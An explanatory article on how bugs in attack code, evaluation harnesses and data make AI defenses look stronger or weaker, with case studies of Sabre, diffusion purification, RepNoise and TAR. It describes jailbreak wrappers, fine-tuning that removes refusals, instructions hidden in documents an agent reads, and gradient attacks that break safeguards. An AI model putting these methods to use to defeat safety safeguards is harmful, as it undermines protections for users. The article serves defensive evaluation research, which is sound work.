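# Code Errors and Artifact Review in the Evaluation of AI Safety Defenses

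## How a code defect can make a defense look strong

Since about 2013, researchers have proposed hundreds of defenses, which are methods for keeping a machine-learning model correct or safe while someone tries to make it fail. The evidence that a defense works is nearly always an experiment in software. The defense's inventors write or borrow a program that attacks the defended model, run it many times, and publish how often the attack succeeded. A fault in that program can make the count wrong, so a defense that stops almost nothing can look excellent. A defense can also fail because the idea behind it is bad, even when the code is correct. Researchers have tried to distinguish code errors from bad ideas by auditing the code of single defenses, attacking many defenses at once, rerunning published work, and counting bugs in the underlying software.

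Most defenses target one of three kinds of attack. The oldest is the adversarial example, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines as an input built to force a wrong output from a machine-learning system. For example, shifting every pixel in a photograph of a road sign by an amount too small for a person to notice can make a self-driving car's classifier mistake it for a different sign. Researchers usually cap the change to each pixel at a number ε (epsilon), such as 8 of its 255 brightness levels.

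A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do something it was trained to refuse. For example, someone who wants instructions for a weapon might ask for a novel scene in which a chemist explains the steps. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 100 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside wrapper texts. The model produced harmful output for 5 of the plain requests and 27 of the wrapped ones.

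The third kind, the fine-tuning attack, requires the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. Developers of open-weight models publish these, so anyone can download a copy and train it further on examples in which an assistant answers harmful questions. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) notes that a few steps of such training had been enough to stop models from refusing. (Defenses of language models are usually called safeguards.) Filters around the model don't help against this attack because, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) explains, the developer can't control what goes into or comes out of a copy on someone else's computer.

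### What a defense paper claims and measures

A defense paper describes a method and states a threat model, meaning the goals, knowledge and powers of the attacker the method is supposed to withstand. It then reports a result, which for image classifiers is robust accuracy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) reported 89% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 46% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), both against the strongest attacks they tried. Their method, adversarial training, includes adversarial examples in training so that the model learns to classify them correctly.

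*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) defines robust accuracy as the share of images that a model classifies correctly and continues to classify correctly under *every* change of size ε or less. Checking every change is generally computationally intractable, so papers use the same name for a weaker measure, the share of images that the model still classified correctly under the particular attack the researchers ran.

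For language models, the usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its goal. A judge, which may be a simple program or another model, decides whether each response counts as harmful. A low ASR is good for the defense, but it too covers only the attacks that someone tried. In its conclusion, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* limits its claim of robustness to the testing "that we consider".

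### How a gradient attack works, and how it stalls

The standard attack on image classifiers is projected gradient descent (PGD). Write x for the image, y for its correct label, f for the model and δ for the change that the attacker adds. A loss function L gives a high value when the model is wrong. PGD starts with δ at zero, or at a random small value, and repeats one update:

δ ← P( δ + α · sign( ∇L( f(x + δ), y ) ) )

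The gradient ∇L holds one number per pixel, positive if brightening that pixel would raise the loss and negative if darkening it would. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each pixel moves by the same small step α. P then brings any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back within that limit. This works very fast against an undefended classifier. Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three updates per image on one widely used network, while defended models can take thousands.

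If PGD fails to break a defense, that is some evidence that the defense is strong. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. But this reasoning holds only if the gradient carries useful information, and some defenses destroy that information.

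If a defense rounds every pixel to a few fixed levels before classifying the image, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient and its sign are zero and δ stays at its starting value. The attack returns essentially the original image, and the program counts it as having withstood the attack, even though the images that would fool the model still exist. This is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes other ways it can happen. A defense can add randomness that makes each gradient unreliable, or chain so many computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. Designers may do any of this unintentionally. Defensive distillation, an early defense, had a numerical problem in which the model's outputs saturated and the attack could no longer compute a usable gradient. *Indicators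 of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) reports that robust accuracy fell from 95% to 1% when the attack followed the model's raw scores instead.

### Why the errors lean one way

An altered image that fools a model proves that the model is vulnerable, but a failed attack shows very little about robustness, because a better attack might succeed. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none exists. The best possible attack determines true robustness, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on it, and a measured attack success rate (ASR) is a lower bound on the best attack's rate. A code defect that weakens the attack loosens these bounds and raises the published robust accuracy.

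Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly when it is not under attack, and a correctly implemented attack makes it misclassify 90 of them. If a defect in the attack code makes the attack fail on 80 of those 90, it succeeds on only 10 images, and the paper reports a robust accuracy of 90%. The true figure is at most 10%, and it could be lower, since a stronger attack might also succeed on some of the remaining 10 images.

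People tend to look for bugs when a result disappoints them. Developers will check their code if a defect makes a new defense look useless, but they can mistake the result for success if it makes the defense look excellent. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in how they were applied, and that such errors are hard to catch. Reviewers may not correct for this habit either. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) argues that they find a claim of near-perfect robustness more tempting than a claim of marginal improvement.

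The upper-bound argument holds only if every recorded success is real. This is easy to check for images, but for language models it depends on the judge. If a share α of responses is truly harmful, and the judge catches a share t of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the reported ASR is α·t + (1 − α)·f. With α at 2%, t at 100% and f at 10%, that is about 12%. Repeated tries make the problem worse. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the chance of at least one false success in K independent tries as 1 − (1 − f)^K, so a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would record false successes on about 60% of requests after 90 tries at each. Scoring errors can thus make a defense look weaker than it is, and can even reverse the order of two attacks if the judge makes different mistakes on each.

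### Where the defect can sit

A defect may be in the defense's own code, so that the software doesn't do what the paper describes. For example, a safeguard may skip some of the replies it was supposed to check, or a step that has a useful gradient in the paper may have none in the code. The missing gradient also disables an attack that relies on it.

The defect may be in the attack code. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most widely used Python attack libraries returned the last image the attack had reached, even when an earlier one had already fooled the model. An attack that succeeded at step 40 but no longer fooled the model at step 100 therefore counted as a failure. In their reruns of two published evaluations, this happened on 23% and 33% of the images. Robust accuracy fell from 67% to 9% and from 32% to 0% after repair, but the team also added iterations and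 averaged over noise, so the library defect explains only part of the drop.

An evaluation harness is the code that loads data, formats prompts, runs trials and scores them. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited a harness for agents, which are language models that operate tools such as e-mail and databases. The attacks were instructions hidden in documents that the agent would read. The harness planted an instruction only if a free-text field matched one of four exact phrases, and otherwise continued without a warning. As a result, 39 of 43 attacks never reached the agent, yet all 43 counted as trials, which lowered the measured attack success rate (ASR). A second fault raised the ASR. The harness recorded a success whenever the agent used the tool that the attacker wanted, even if the agent used it for the user's own task. On recorded runs, this rule gave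 an ASR of 21.7%, while a check of what the agent did with the tool gave 1.2%.

How common such faults are is a separate question. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines the released code of four other harnesses and a benchmark for a related risk, that a harness passes a defense the wrong one of several text fields. The paper describes a risk in how harnesses are structured and one case where the fault occurred, but it identifies no published score that the fault is known to have inflated.

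The last place a defect can occur is the software environment, which includes library versions, hardware and number formats. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* that many mathematical operations give slightly different results on different hardware and in different implementations. PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so a rounding error that turns a tiny number into zero, or flips its sign, changes the whole step for that pixel. Whether such errors have often determined if a defense appeared to work is much less clear than for defects in the other three places.

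### Repair the code and measure again

Reviewers who find a defect still need to test whether the defense works, because the defect may hide a failed idea, keep a good idea from working, or not change the conclusion. They can do this by repairing the code, changing nothing else, and measuring again. If the score drops to about the level of an undefended model, the defect was hiding a failure. For example, when Carlini repaired one line in the evaluation of the image defense Sabre, Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0%. If the score improves, the defect was weakening the defense.

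Code errors that make a working idea look broken are harder to find, perhaps because authors fix them before anyone else sees them. They appear among baselines, the older methods a paper runs for comparison. Carlini contends that the Sabre paper implemented adversarial training incorrectly, so that attacks on MNIST succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with an established figure of 11%. The Sabre team replies that it deliberately trained against a weaker attack, with 7 steps instead of the original 40. If Carlini is right, the error made a working baseline look broken and Sabre look better by comparison.

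Luo and colleagues report a defect in their own code that did not change their conclusions. When their program resumed from saved results, it checked only how many results there were, not which prompts they belonged to. The full run therefore picked up files left by a short pilot run, and 240 responses and 320 scores were attached to the wrong prompts. After the repair, ten of the fifteen affected rows of results stayed the same and five changed, some in favour of the paper's thesis. The conclusions held partly by luck, because most of the misplaced records belonged to harmless prompts, which the main measures ignore.

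Changing nothing else is the hard part. Shaw's comparison of 21.7% with 1.2% does this well, because both scoring rules ran over the same recorded behaviour. Shaw also reports that a small open model's ASR went from 62.8% under the old harness to 0% under the new one. This difference is larger but harder to attribute to any one change, since the new harness changed the attack delivery, the scoring and the simulated environment together.

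A good score after the code is repaired doesn't prove that the idea behind a defense works, because the score is still an upper bound on robustness. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) raised the ASR of safeguards from below 10% to between 16% and 96% with well-known jailbreaking methods that nobody had systematically tried on them. Earlier tests had concentrated on fine-tuning, so the safeguards could look strong even without a bug.

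### Why rerunning the code does not settle it

Reproduction means obtaining a paper's results again with the authors' own code and data. Replication means testing the claim again with independently written code or new data. Fields and even individual authors use these terms differently. Raff and colleagues reviewed 101 papers on the subject and found the terms used interchangeably for what they class as eight separate concerns. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) follows the US National Academies' definitions and notes that the ACM, the main professional society for computing, harmonized its definition in 2020.

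The distinction matters because a reproduction repeats the defect. In the example of the 100 images, a second team that downloads and runs the code will see the attack stall on the same 80 images and will get 90% again, perhaps to the last decimal. This confirms that the program produced the number, but not that the program does what the paper describes. A conference that awards the paper a badge based on such a rerun hasn't checked that either. Olszewski and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to their own study that bad code that leads to erroneous claims will propagate through a reproducibility study.

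A replication is more likely to expose the bug, since a second team writing its own attack is unlikely to make the same mistake. If it gets 10%, though, somebody still has to find out why the results differ. The first team may have a bug, the second team may have one, or the paper may have left out a detail that matters. Replication also takes a lot of work. According to Carlini and colleagues, *Obfuscated Gradients* spent five times as long rewriting a set of 2018 defenses as it did evaluating their security. Released code spares the next team most of that work, and without the code nobody can fix one line and keep the rest unchanged.

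## Image-classifier defenses whose code was audited

The best-documented one-line code fixes concern Sabre, a defense accepted at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), a top computer security conference. *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed filtering an input's frequencies and then reconstructing the input before classification, to remove small adversarial changes. The method was meant to withstand even attackers who know the model's architecture and weights. Nicholas Carlini, who has broken more than 30 published defenses, found the first evidence against it in the paper's own figures.

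### Impossible numbers in the figures

An MNIST pixel runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and in most papers the attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3. Diallo and Patras also plotted accuracy at larger limits, including 0.5. At that limit an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, because no pixel is more than 0.5 away from middle grey. No model or defense can then tell the ten digits apart, so accuracy can be no higher than about 10%.

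Sabre's curve was far above that. Carlini's post *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024) puts it at over 60%, while his paper on Sabre gives 92.66%, a value that GPT-4 read off a figure and Carlini then checked. Both values are impossible, though they differ.

The figures also showed higher accuracy for Sabre under attack (94%) than without an attack (83%). Diallo and Patras replied that their defense removes noise from the inputs, which raises accuracy. Carlini answered that an attack that returns the image unchanged would leave accuracy at 83%, making it stronger than the attacks in the paper.

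Signs like these prove that an evaluation contains an error, but not where it is. In the same post, Carlini criticises a defense from S&P 2023 whose paper reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time with a limit of 2.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 1 already lets the attacker swap in a completely different picture. Carlini had the code for Sabre, but he didn't trace this other defense's result to a line of code, and the mistake could be in the attack, the scoring or even the plotting.

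### Four versions of Sabre

The first bug involves backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a standard technique for attacking defenses that contain a step with no usable gradient. *Attack, Defense, and BPDA*, a tutorial for the Python attack library advertorch, explains that the attacker runs the real step forward but computes the gradient through a similar, differentiable function. The tutorial uses the simplest substitute, a function that returns its input unchanged. If the real step does have a useful gradient, BPDA replaces it with a cruder one.

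The evaluation code for Sabre applied BPDA to the defense's entire input transformation. Carlini removed the BPDA wrapper so that the gradient went through the transformation itself, and robust accuracy fell to 0%. BPDA affects only the gradient, so removing it changed the attack but not how the defended model classifies any image.

Diallo and Patras replied that their first code release was incomplete, and they released a second version. This version rounds pixel values, a step the paper doesn't mention. The line that sets the precision, reproduced in Carlini's post, rounds to whole numbers when the attacker's limit is 0.08 or more and to one decimal place when it is smaller. At the usual MNIST limit of 0.3, every pixel therefore becomes 0 or 1. This removes some attacks, since a black pixel raised to 0.3 goes back to 0. At the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 (about 0.03), rounding to tenths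 can enlarge the attacker's change. A pixel at 0.24 rounds to 0.2, but if the attacker moves it to 0.26 it rounds to 0.3, so a change of 0.02 becomes a change of 0.1.

The first version of the evaluation code had used BPDA where it did harm. The second version did not use it for rounding, where the attack needed it because rounding also flattens the gradient. The code instead called a function named diff_round, presumably a smooth approximation of rounding, but the attack still couldn't follow its gradient. When Carlini wrapped that one call in BPDA, robust accuracy dropped below baseline levels.

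The authors said they had left the rounding out of the paper because it wasn't fundamental to the method and space was short. Carlini objected that if the rounding wasn't needed, the defense should have survived the first repair without it, and if it was needed, the paper should have described it.

After the second break, the authors told Carlini that the fix needed another adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. Carlini emailed them six times over six weeks asking for the code or a description, then asked the program chairs, but received neither. He published the two breaks on 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference. Later that month the authors sent a third version, which changed about 300 lines and again included components that their paper doesn't describe. Carlini commented out one line during the attack, and robust accuracy fell to 0% again. Carlini's paper also covers a fourth version,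 which another one-line change broke, though the cause of that break is unresolved.

The Sabre paper still appeared in the conference proceedings, and Diallo presented it on the second day. Its entry in the computer science bibliography dblp shows no correction or retraction.

I think it would be a mistake to count this as four tests of one idea.

 

The first break tested the published method and showed that it had no measurable robustness, which the defect had concealed. The later versions are different defenses that share a name and some code. Their failures don't prove that frequency filtering can never help, but no robustness figure for the idea has held up under a correct attack.

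### How diffusion purification works, and why its gradient is hard to compute

Sabre's bugs affected one paper, but similar faults turned up in the code that several research groups used to attack diffusion-based purification, a much more widely studied defense. In purification, a defender cleans each input before classifying it. *MANI-Pure* (2025) calls diffusion models the backbone of modern purification. These networks are trained to turn random noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time.

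DiffPure, one of the main examples, first mixes the input x with random noise z:

x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original image is kept. It must be low enough for the noise to mask the attacker's small changes, but high enough to leave the object recognisable. The diffusion model then removes the noise, in 100 steps for a CIFAR-10 image, and the result is passed to the classifier. A variant called GDMP also guides each step towards the original input to preserve the image's content.

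A PGD attack on this defense has to compute the gradient back through all 100 steps, each of which runs a large network. Storing every intermediate result takes more memory than a graphics processor has. Attackers therefore use checkpointing, which saves only the image at each step and recalculates the rest on the way back. The gradient is correct only if the recalculation matches the original run. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024; published at NeurIPS 2025) inspected earlier attacks and described five faults, most of them mismatches between the recalculation and the original run.

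The first has more to do with the amount of computation required than with a bug. Purification is random, so an attacker averages the gradient over several purifications of the same image. Earlier attacks typically used 10 to 20. Kassis and colleagues found that the average kept getting steadier up to about 64 purifications, and they wrote code that runs up to 128 in parallel.

The second fault is a rounding error in the time of each step. A popular library for these calculations, torchsde, stores the times in one number format. Checkpointing code that recalculates them in another format gets slightly different values, and the differences build up over 100 steps. At DiffPure's usual setting, Kassis and colleagues measured a relative error of 100%, meaning the difference between the faulty and correct gradients was as large as the correct gradient. They describe the faulty gradient as nearly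 orthogonal to the correct one, which doesn't follow from that number alone. They say several earlier attacks "likely" used torchsde, but don't confirm it, so it isn't clear how many published results this fault affected.

The third fault, unreproduced randomness, hardly matters for DiffPure because the random noise cancels out of its gradient. The remaining mismatch, which arises when the graphics processor uses different routines during the backward pass, caused a relative error of less than 0.01%. Failing to replay the same noise could matter more for guided methods, whose guidance may be random.

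Guidance causes a larger problem. In GDMP, the input affects the result both as the image being cleaned and as the guide at every step, but ordinary checkpointing follows only the first path. The guidance is also a gradient, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives, which standard software doesn't compute by default. MimicDiffusion, a later defense, starts from pure noise and uses the input *only* as a guide, so an attack that ignores guidance has no meaningful gradient to follow. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradients and measured 2.73% when a single misclassification in 128 purifications counted as a successful attack. That rule is harsh on the defense, but accuracy was still only 25.78% when the attack had to fool a majority of the 128, so lucky tries can't explain most of the drop.

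The last fault is in the code for DiffHammer, a 2024 attack on purification. DiffHammer used the surrogate method, a shortcut from earlier work that computes the gradient with fewer, larger cleaning steps in place of the many small ones. The images used in this computation have to come from the same large steps, but DiffHammer's code saved images from the small steps and applied the large-step gradient to them. At DiffHammer's settings, the error was again about as large as the correct gradient.

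Each of these error measurements comes from a single CIFAR-10 image. They show that the faults can ruin a gradient, but measuring how much robust accuracy the faults added requires full attacks.

### Separating the gradients from the protocol

Kassis and colleagues changed the scoring as well as the gradients. Most earlier papers purified the final attacked image once and checked whether the classifier got it right. Purification is random, so the result can change from one try to the next. If an attacked image fools the defense 7% of the time, a single check will usually record a failed attack, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. The stricter protocol purifies the image several times at each step of the attack and counts a single misclassification as a successful attack.

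Their experiments allow a rough separation of the two effects. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, before and after each change.

| What changed | What stayed the same | DiffPure | GDMP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradients | One purification of the final image | 62 → 48 | 25 → 20 |
| Gradients | 20 purifications of the final image | 56 → 31 | 41 → 11 |
| Gradients | DiffHammer attack, 10 purifications per step | 23 → 10 | 28 → 8 |
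| Protocol (from 1 purification per step to 10) | Repaired gradients | 35 → 17 | 9 → 7 |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. The 62% for DiffPure comes from an earlier checkpointing attack by Liu and colleagues. Two other attacks had already brought DiffPure down to 47% and 48% under the same protocol, so the repaired gradients didn't improve on the best published result. They did need only 10 attack steps, while earlier work had used up to 100. The 5-point change for GDMP is also small. Kassis and colleagues tested 256 images, so the change represents about 13 images, and they report no error bars.

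The gradient repair matters much more in the next two rows, where an attack gets several chances. The third row is probably the cleanest comparison, because it runs the same attack with the old and new gradients, and robust accuracy drops by more than half. The protocol then barely lowers robust accuracy any further for GDMP, but halves what remains for DiffPure. The table may understate the effect on DiffPure, because even the version with one purification per step gives the attacker a new try at every step.

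The faults also misled people who design attacks. Two specialised attacks, DiffHammer and DiffAttack, had seemed to beat the standard method on DiffPure. Once all three used correct gradients and had to fool the classifier on a majority of ten purifications, DiffPure's accuracy was 38% or 39% under each attack, a difference of three images.

The evidence is mixed on whether purification itself is flawed or was just badly tested. Its designers assumed that the diffusion model's output would look like a natural image, with the attacker's changes gone. Kassis and colleagues argue that this can't be relied on, because the diffusion model is itself a neural network and an attacker with the right gradient can steer its output. The low scores fit that argument, but a defender who takes a majority vote over 128 purifications still keeps 48% accuracy with DiffPure and 33% with GDMP. Kassis and colleagues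 reduce both to about 3% or less with a further attack, but it replaces the usual cap on changes to each pixel with a limit on how different the image looks, so it tests a different claim from the one the original papers made.

### An attack that exceeded its own limit

A bug can also make a good attack look better than it is. *Ensemble everything everywhere*, a defense that Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan published in 2024, gives the model several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and collects predictions from many of its layers. It combines these predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which adjusts the scores and takes the third-highest score for each class across the layers. The paper showed that attacks on the model made interpretable changes to images, such as adding features of the target class, which many researchers take as a sign of real robustness.

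Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) argued in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the randomness and CrossMax were masking the gradient. Under a standard set of attacks, the defense kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Zhang and colleagues first attacked a copy of the model that used a plain average in place of CrossMax. They then transferred the resulting images to the real model and refined them with a few more steps, averaging the gradient over the randomness. This lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 20%. Repeating the refinement lowered accuracy to 4% on CIFAR-10 and about 1% or less on CIFAR-100.

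Fort tried to reproduce the attack with new code that tracked the size of every change, and got inconsistent results. The cause was that the attack's code limited the change in each round but not the total. It correctly kept every pixel within 8/255 of the image that the round started from, but each new round started from the previous round's output, so the changes could add up. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, measured changes of about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four. The default was 20 rounds, which allowed up to 160/255. From the sixteenth round on, the code would have allowed the attack to turn any image solid grey, which no defense can survive, by the same argument as for grey squares.

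Jie Zhang confirmed the error by email on 10 December 2024, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, apologised for it publicly two days later. Zhang and colleagues then corrected the attack and published new figures of 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. They thanked Fort and recommended using a separate script to check that attacked images stay within the limit.

The bug exaggerated the attack's success, but the defense still lost most of its claimed robustness. The 11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about the 10% expected from guessing, while the 14% on CIFAR-100 is well above the 1% expected there. Fort reports a preliminary figure of over 20% on CIFAR-100 with correct limits. This doesn't conflict with the 14%, because it is for a stronger model than the demonstration version that Zhang's team attacked.

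Fort also questions whether all the remaining successes should count. At a lecture, Fort showed the audience two attacked images, a house that the model classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain. When asked to choose from a short list of classes, most people chose the same class as the model. If an attack also changes what people see, it seems unfair to count it as a failure of the model. But two images and a restricted list of answers can't show how often this happens.

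### How auditors choose their cases

A code audit can establish a cause in a way that few other methods can. In the first repair of Sabre, Fort identified the exact variable that carried the wrong image into the next round. Causes are harder to isolate in the purification results, because most of the comparisons also involve different numbers of attack steps or different test images, but the faults are still visible in the code.

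These audits don't show how common such defects are, because nobody picked the cases at random. Carlini attacked Sabre when its figures already contained impossible numbers, and remarks that defenses with such signs are usually easy to break. In *Why I attack* (2024), Carlini gives the enjoyment of solving puzzles as the reason for doing this work. Fort checked an attack on Fort's own defense, and so had a strong reason to look closely. Kassis and colleagues were building a tool to replace the code they criticised.

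Suppose 5 of 100 published defenses have impossible numbers in their figures, and all 5 have a bug. An auditor who checks only those 5 will find a bug every time, whether the other 95 papers contain 90 bugs or none. Auditors probably also write up their findings less often when they find nothing wrong.

Audits also depend on what researchers release. Zhang and colleagues attacked the version of *Ensemble everything everywhere* that they could train from the public code, because the larger models and the code for training them weren't public. Carlini waited six weeks for a version of Sabre that had been promised but that outsiders hadn't seen. Audits will miss many of the worst defects if researchers with the messiest code are the least likely to release it. But if those researchers are the most likely to attract suspicion, the defenses that get audited will have more defects than defenses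 in general. Single cases can't show which effect is larger.

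## Language-model safeguards whose results changed with the code

Line-by-line audits like Carlini's audit of Sabre are rarer for language models. The most detailed one covers RepNoise and TAR, two safeguards from 2024 designed to survive fine-tuning. Their developers released the protected models and the test code, so another team could rerun the tests and change one part at a time.

### How RepNoise and TAR work

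Fine-tuning can make a model give answers it previously refused, because the knowledge is usually still in its weights. RepNoise and TAR both try to remove that knowledge in a way that fine-tuning can't easily undo.

Rosati and colleagues published RepNoise in 2024. It changes a model's internal representations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer computes from a text. Training minimises

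L = L_retain − α · L_forget + β · L_noise

L_retain is the model's prediction error on ordinary text, so keeping it low preserves the model's usefulness. L_forget is the error on answers to harmful questions, and the minus sign rewards the model for predicting those answers badly. L_noise measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random noise. α and β set the balance among the three terms. Rosati and colleagues reported that the protected model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They also used a classifier to score the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1.

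*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* proposes TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which scrambles representations in a similar way and then trains the model against simulated attacks. In each round, the training program simulates 64 steps of fine-tuning on forbidden material, then adjusts the original weights so that the attacked model's predictions on that material stay close to random guesses. A "retain" dataset of text that the model should still handle normally limits the damage to its other abilities.

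TAR's developers measured success with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge related to weapons without asking for anything dangerous. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The unprotected model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gets about 70% on the biosecurity questions. The safeguard works if accuracy is still near 25% after an attack.

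### Five runs of the same attack

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Qi, Wei and colleagues, including Carlini, reran both evaluations with the released models, code, data and settings.

Fine-tuning programs normally shuffle their examples, but RepNoise's code had shuffling switched off. It also always chose the model's most likely next word, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published figures with those settings, then switched shuffling on and ran each attack five times. The published figures fell within the range of the new results, but at two of the three learning rates (which set the size of each update), the worst run left the model defended with RepNoise about as harmful as the same model without a defense.

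They found the same pattern for TAR. Its developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third restored biosecurity accuracy to about 45%. Over five runs of each attack, the most successful run exceeded 60% accuracy for all three.

Five runs are too few to estimate how often an attack succeeds. But an attacker can repeat the fine-tuning and keep the best result, so a safeguard that fails in one run out of five gives little protection.

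### Replacing the trainer

Qi and colleagues also replaced each team's fine-tuning program with the standard trainer from Hugging Face, whose libraries are widely used for open-weight models. Attacks on TAR became more consistent and generally more successful, and RepNoise became consistently as vulnerable as the undefended model.

Part of the reason may be a bug in RepNoise's attack code. Qi and colleagues found that it computed the training loss on every token, including padding, the filler that makes all examples in a batch equally long. The attack therefore partly trained the model to predict filler. The comparison doesn't isolate this bug, though, because the new code also sampled the model's answers at random, while the old code took the most likely words. An appendix shows this second difference, although the paper's main text says that only the trainer differed.

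RepNoise's data had problems too. About 75% of the test items also appeared in the data the developers used to train and attack the safeguard. It isn't clear whether this favoured the safeguard or the attack, since both involved training on test items. The developers also selected harmful examples by a single label, although the dataset contains repeated questions with conflicting labels. Qi and colleagues built new attack and test sets that shared no items with each other or with the training data, and again found no significant difference between RepNoise and the undefended model. So the overlap can't explain why RepNoise failed in their tests. Because they used the standard trainer, this check doesn't show how much the overlap had changed the original score.

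### The chat template and contaminated data

The standard WMDP evaluation compares how likely the model is to begin its answer with A, B, C or D, and it leaves out the chat template, the markers that show a chat model who is speaking. When Qi and colleagues added the template, the first released version of TAR rose from about 25% on the biosecurity questions to more than 45%, without any fine-tuning.

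Most of this increase came from scoring the answers differently. Under the usual scoring, the template alone raised accuracy only from 24% to 30%. With the template, the model tended to write free-form answers that didn't start with a letter, so the team had GPT-4o and human readers identify which option it had chosen. The usual scoring also underestimated the undefended model's accuracy with the template, putting it at 57%, down from 71% without the template.

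TAR's developers had meanwhile found a fault that explains why the model still had the knowledge. The retain data contained a lot of material from the forget set, so the model had been trained both to forget and to keep some of the same biology. They cleaned the data and trained a second version with the same method and settings. Its accuracy stayed between 24% and 28% in all four prompt formats that Qi and colleagues scored in the usual way. The fault had weakened the original safeguard, but tests in the standard prompt format did not reveal this.

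### A sampler that ignored the seed

The developers' second fault concerned random seeds, the numbers that determine how a program shuffles its data. They had meant to test TAR with attacks that used the data in new orders, but a Hugging Face component for splitting data among several processors replaced their seeds with a default, so the test attacks used only orders that the simulated attacks had already used during training.

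After fixing this, the developers repeated a 1,000-step attack with five different seeds. The attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps in every run and then varied between runs, which agrees with Qi and colleagues' results at 1,000 steps. The revised paper uses 500 steps by default and averages over 26 attacks, with three seeds each. Average accuracy after an attack was 35.2% on biosecurity (compared with 70.5% for the undefended model), 27.1% on chemical security (47.8%) and 28.6% on cybersecurity (46.4%).

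These results are still much better than those of the other safeguards in the paper, which ended up between 61% and 66% on biosecurity. But the revision claims resistance only to attacks of "hundreds of steps", while the first version claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

The average is also a poor measure of the most effective attack. If 24 attacks left accuracy at 33% and two restored it to 60%, the average would still be about 35%. This matters for TAR because its known weakness is LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. LoRA largely broke the first version, but only 2 of the original 28 attacks used it. The revised paper still reports uneven robustness to this kind of fine-tuning, which 2 of its 26 attacks use.

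### What the corrected model lost

With the clean data, TAR removed knowledge more thoroughly, including knowledge it was supposed to keep. Qi and colleagues asked the resulting model 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and often got gibberish. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher when another language model, here GPT-2, assigns the text a lower probability.

| Test | No safeguard | TAR, first version | TAR, corrected |
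| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge (MMLU), % correct | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval), % correct | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench), % | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Perplexity on harmless biology questions | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

The first four rows favor TAR because the team ran each test with and without a beginning-of-text marker and reported the better result. With the marker, the corrected model solved none of the programming problems.

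The revised TAR paper reports an average loss of about 10 percentage points in general knowledge, which matches the MMLU row. TAR's developers didn't report the near-total loss of school mathematics. That loss matters because a safeguard that destroys a model's other abilities can look robust just because there is little left to recover.

### Code, settings, chance or the idea

I sort the findings by their main cause as follows.

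| Finding | Main cause |
| --- | --- |
| RepNoise's result depends on the order of the data | Ordinary randomness |
| TAR's test attacks repeated orders from training | Code defect |
| RepNoise's attack trained on padding | Code defect |
| RepNoise's test items also appear in its training and attack data | Code defect |
| TAR's retain data contained forget-set material | Code defect |
| A standard trainer makes attacks on TAR steadier | Underspecified setting |
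| Prompt format and scoring change TAR's accuracy | Underspecified setting |
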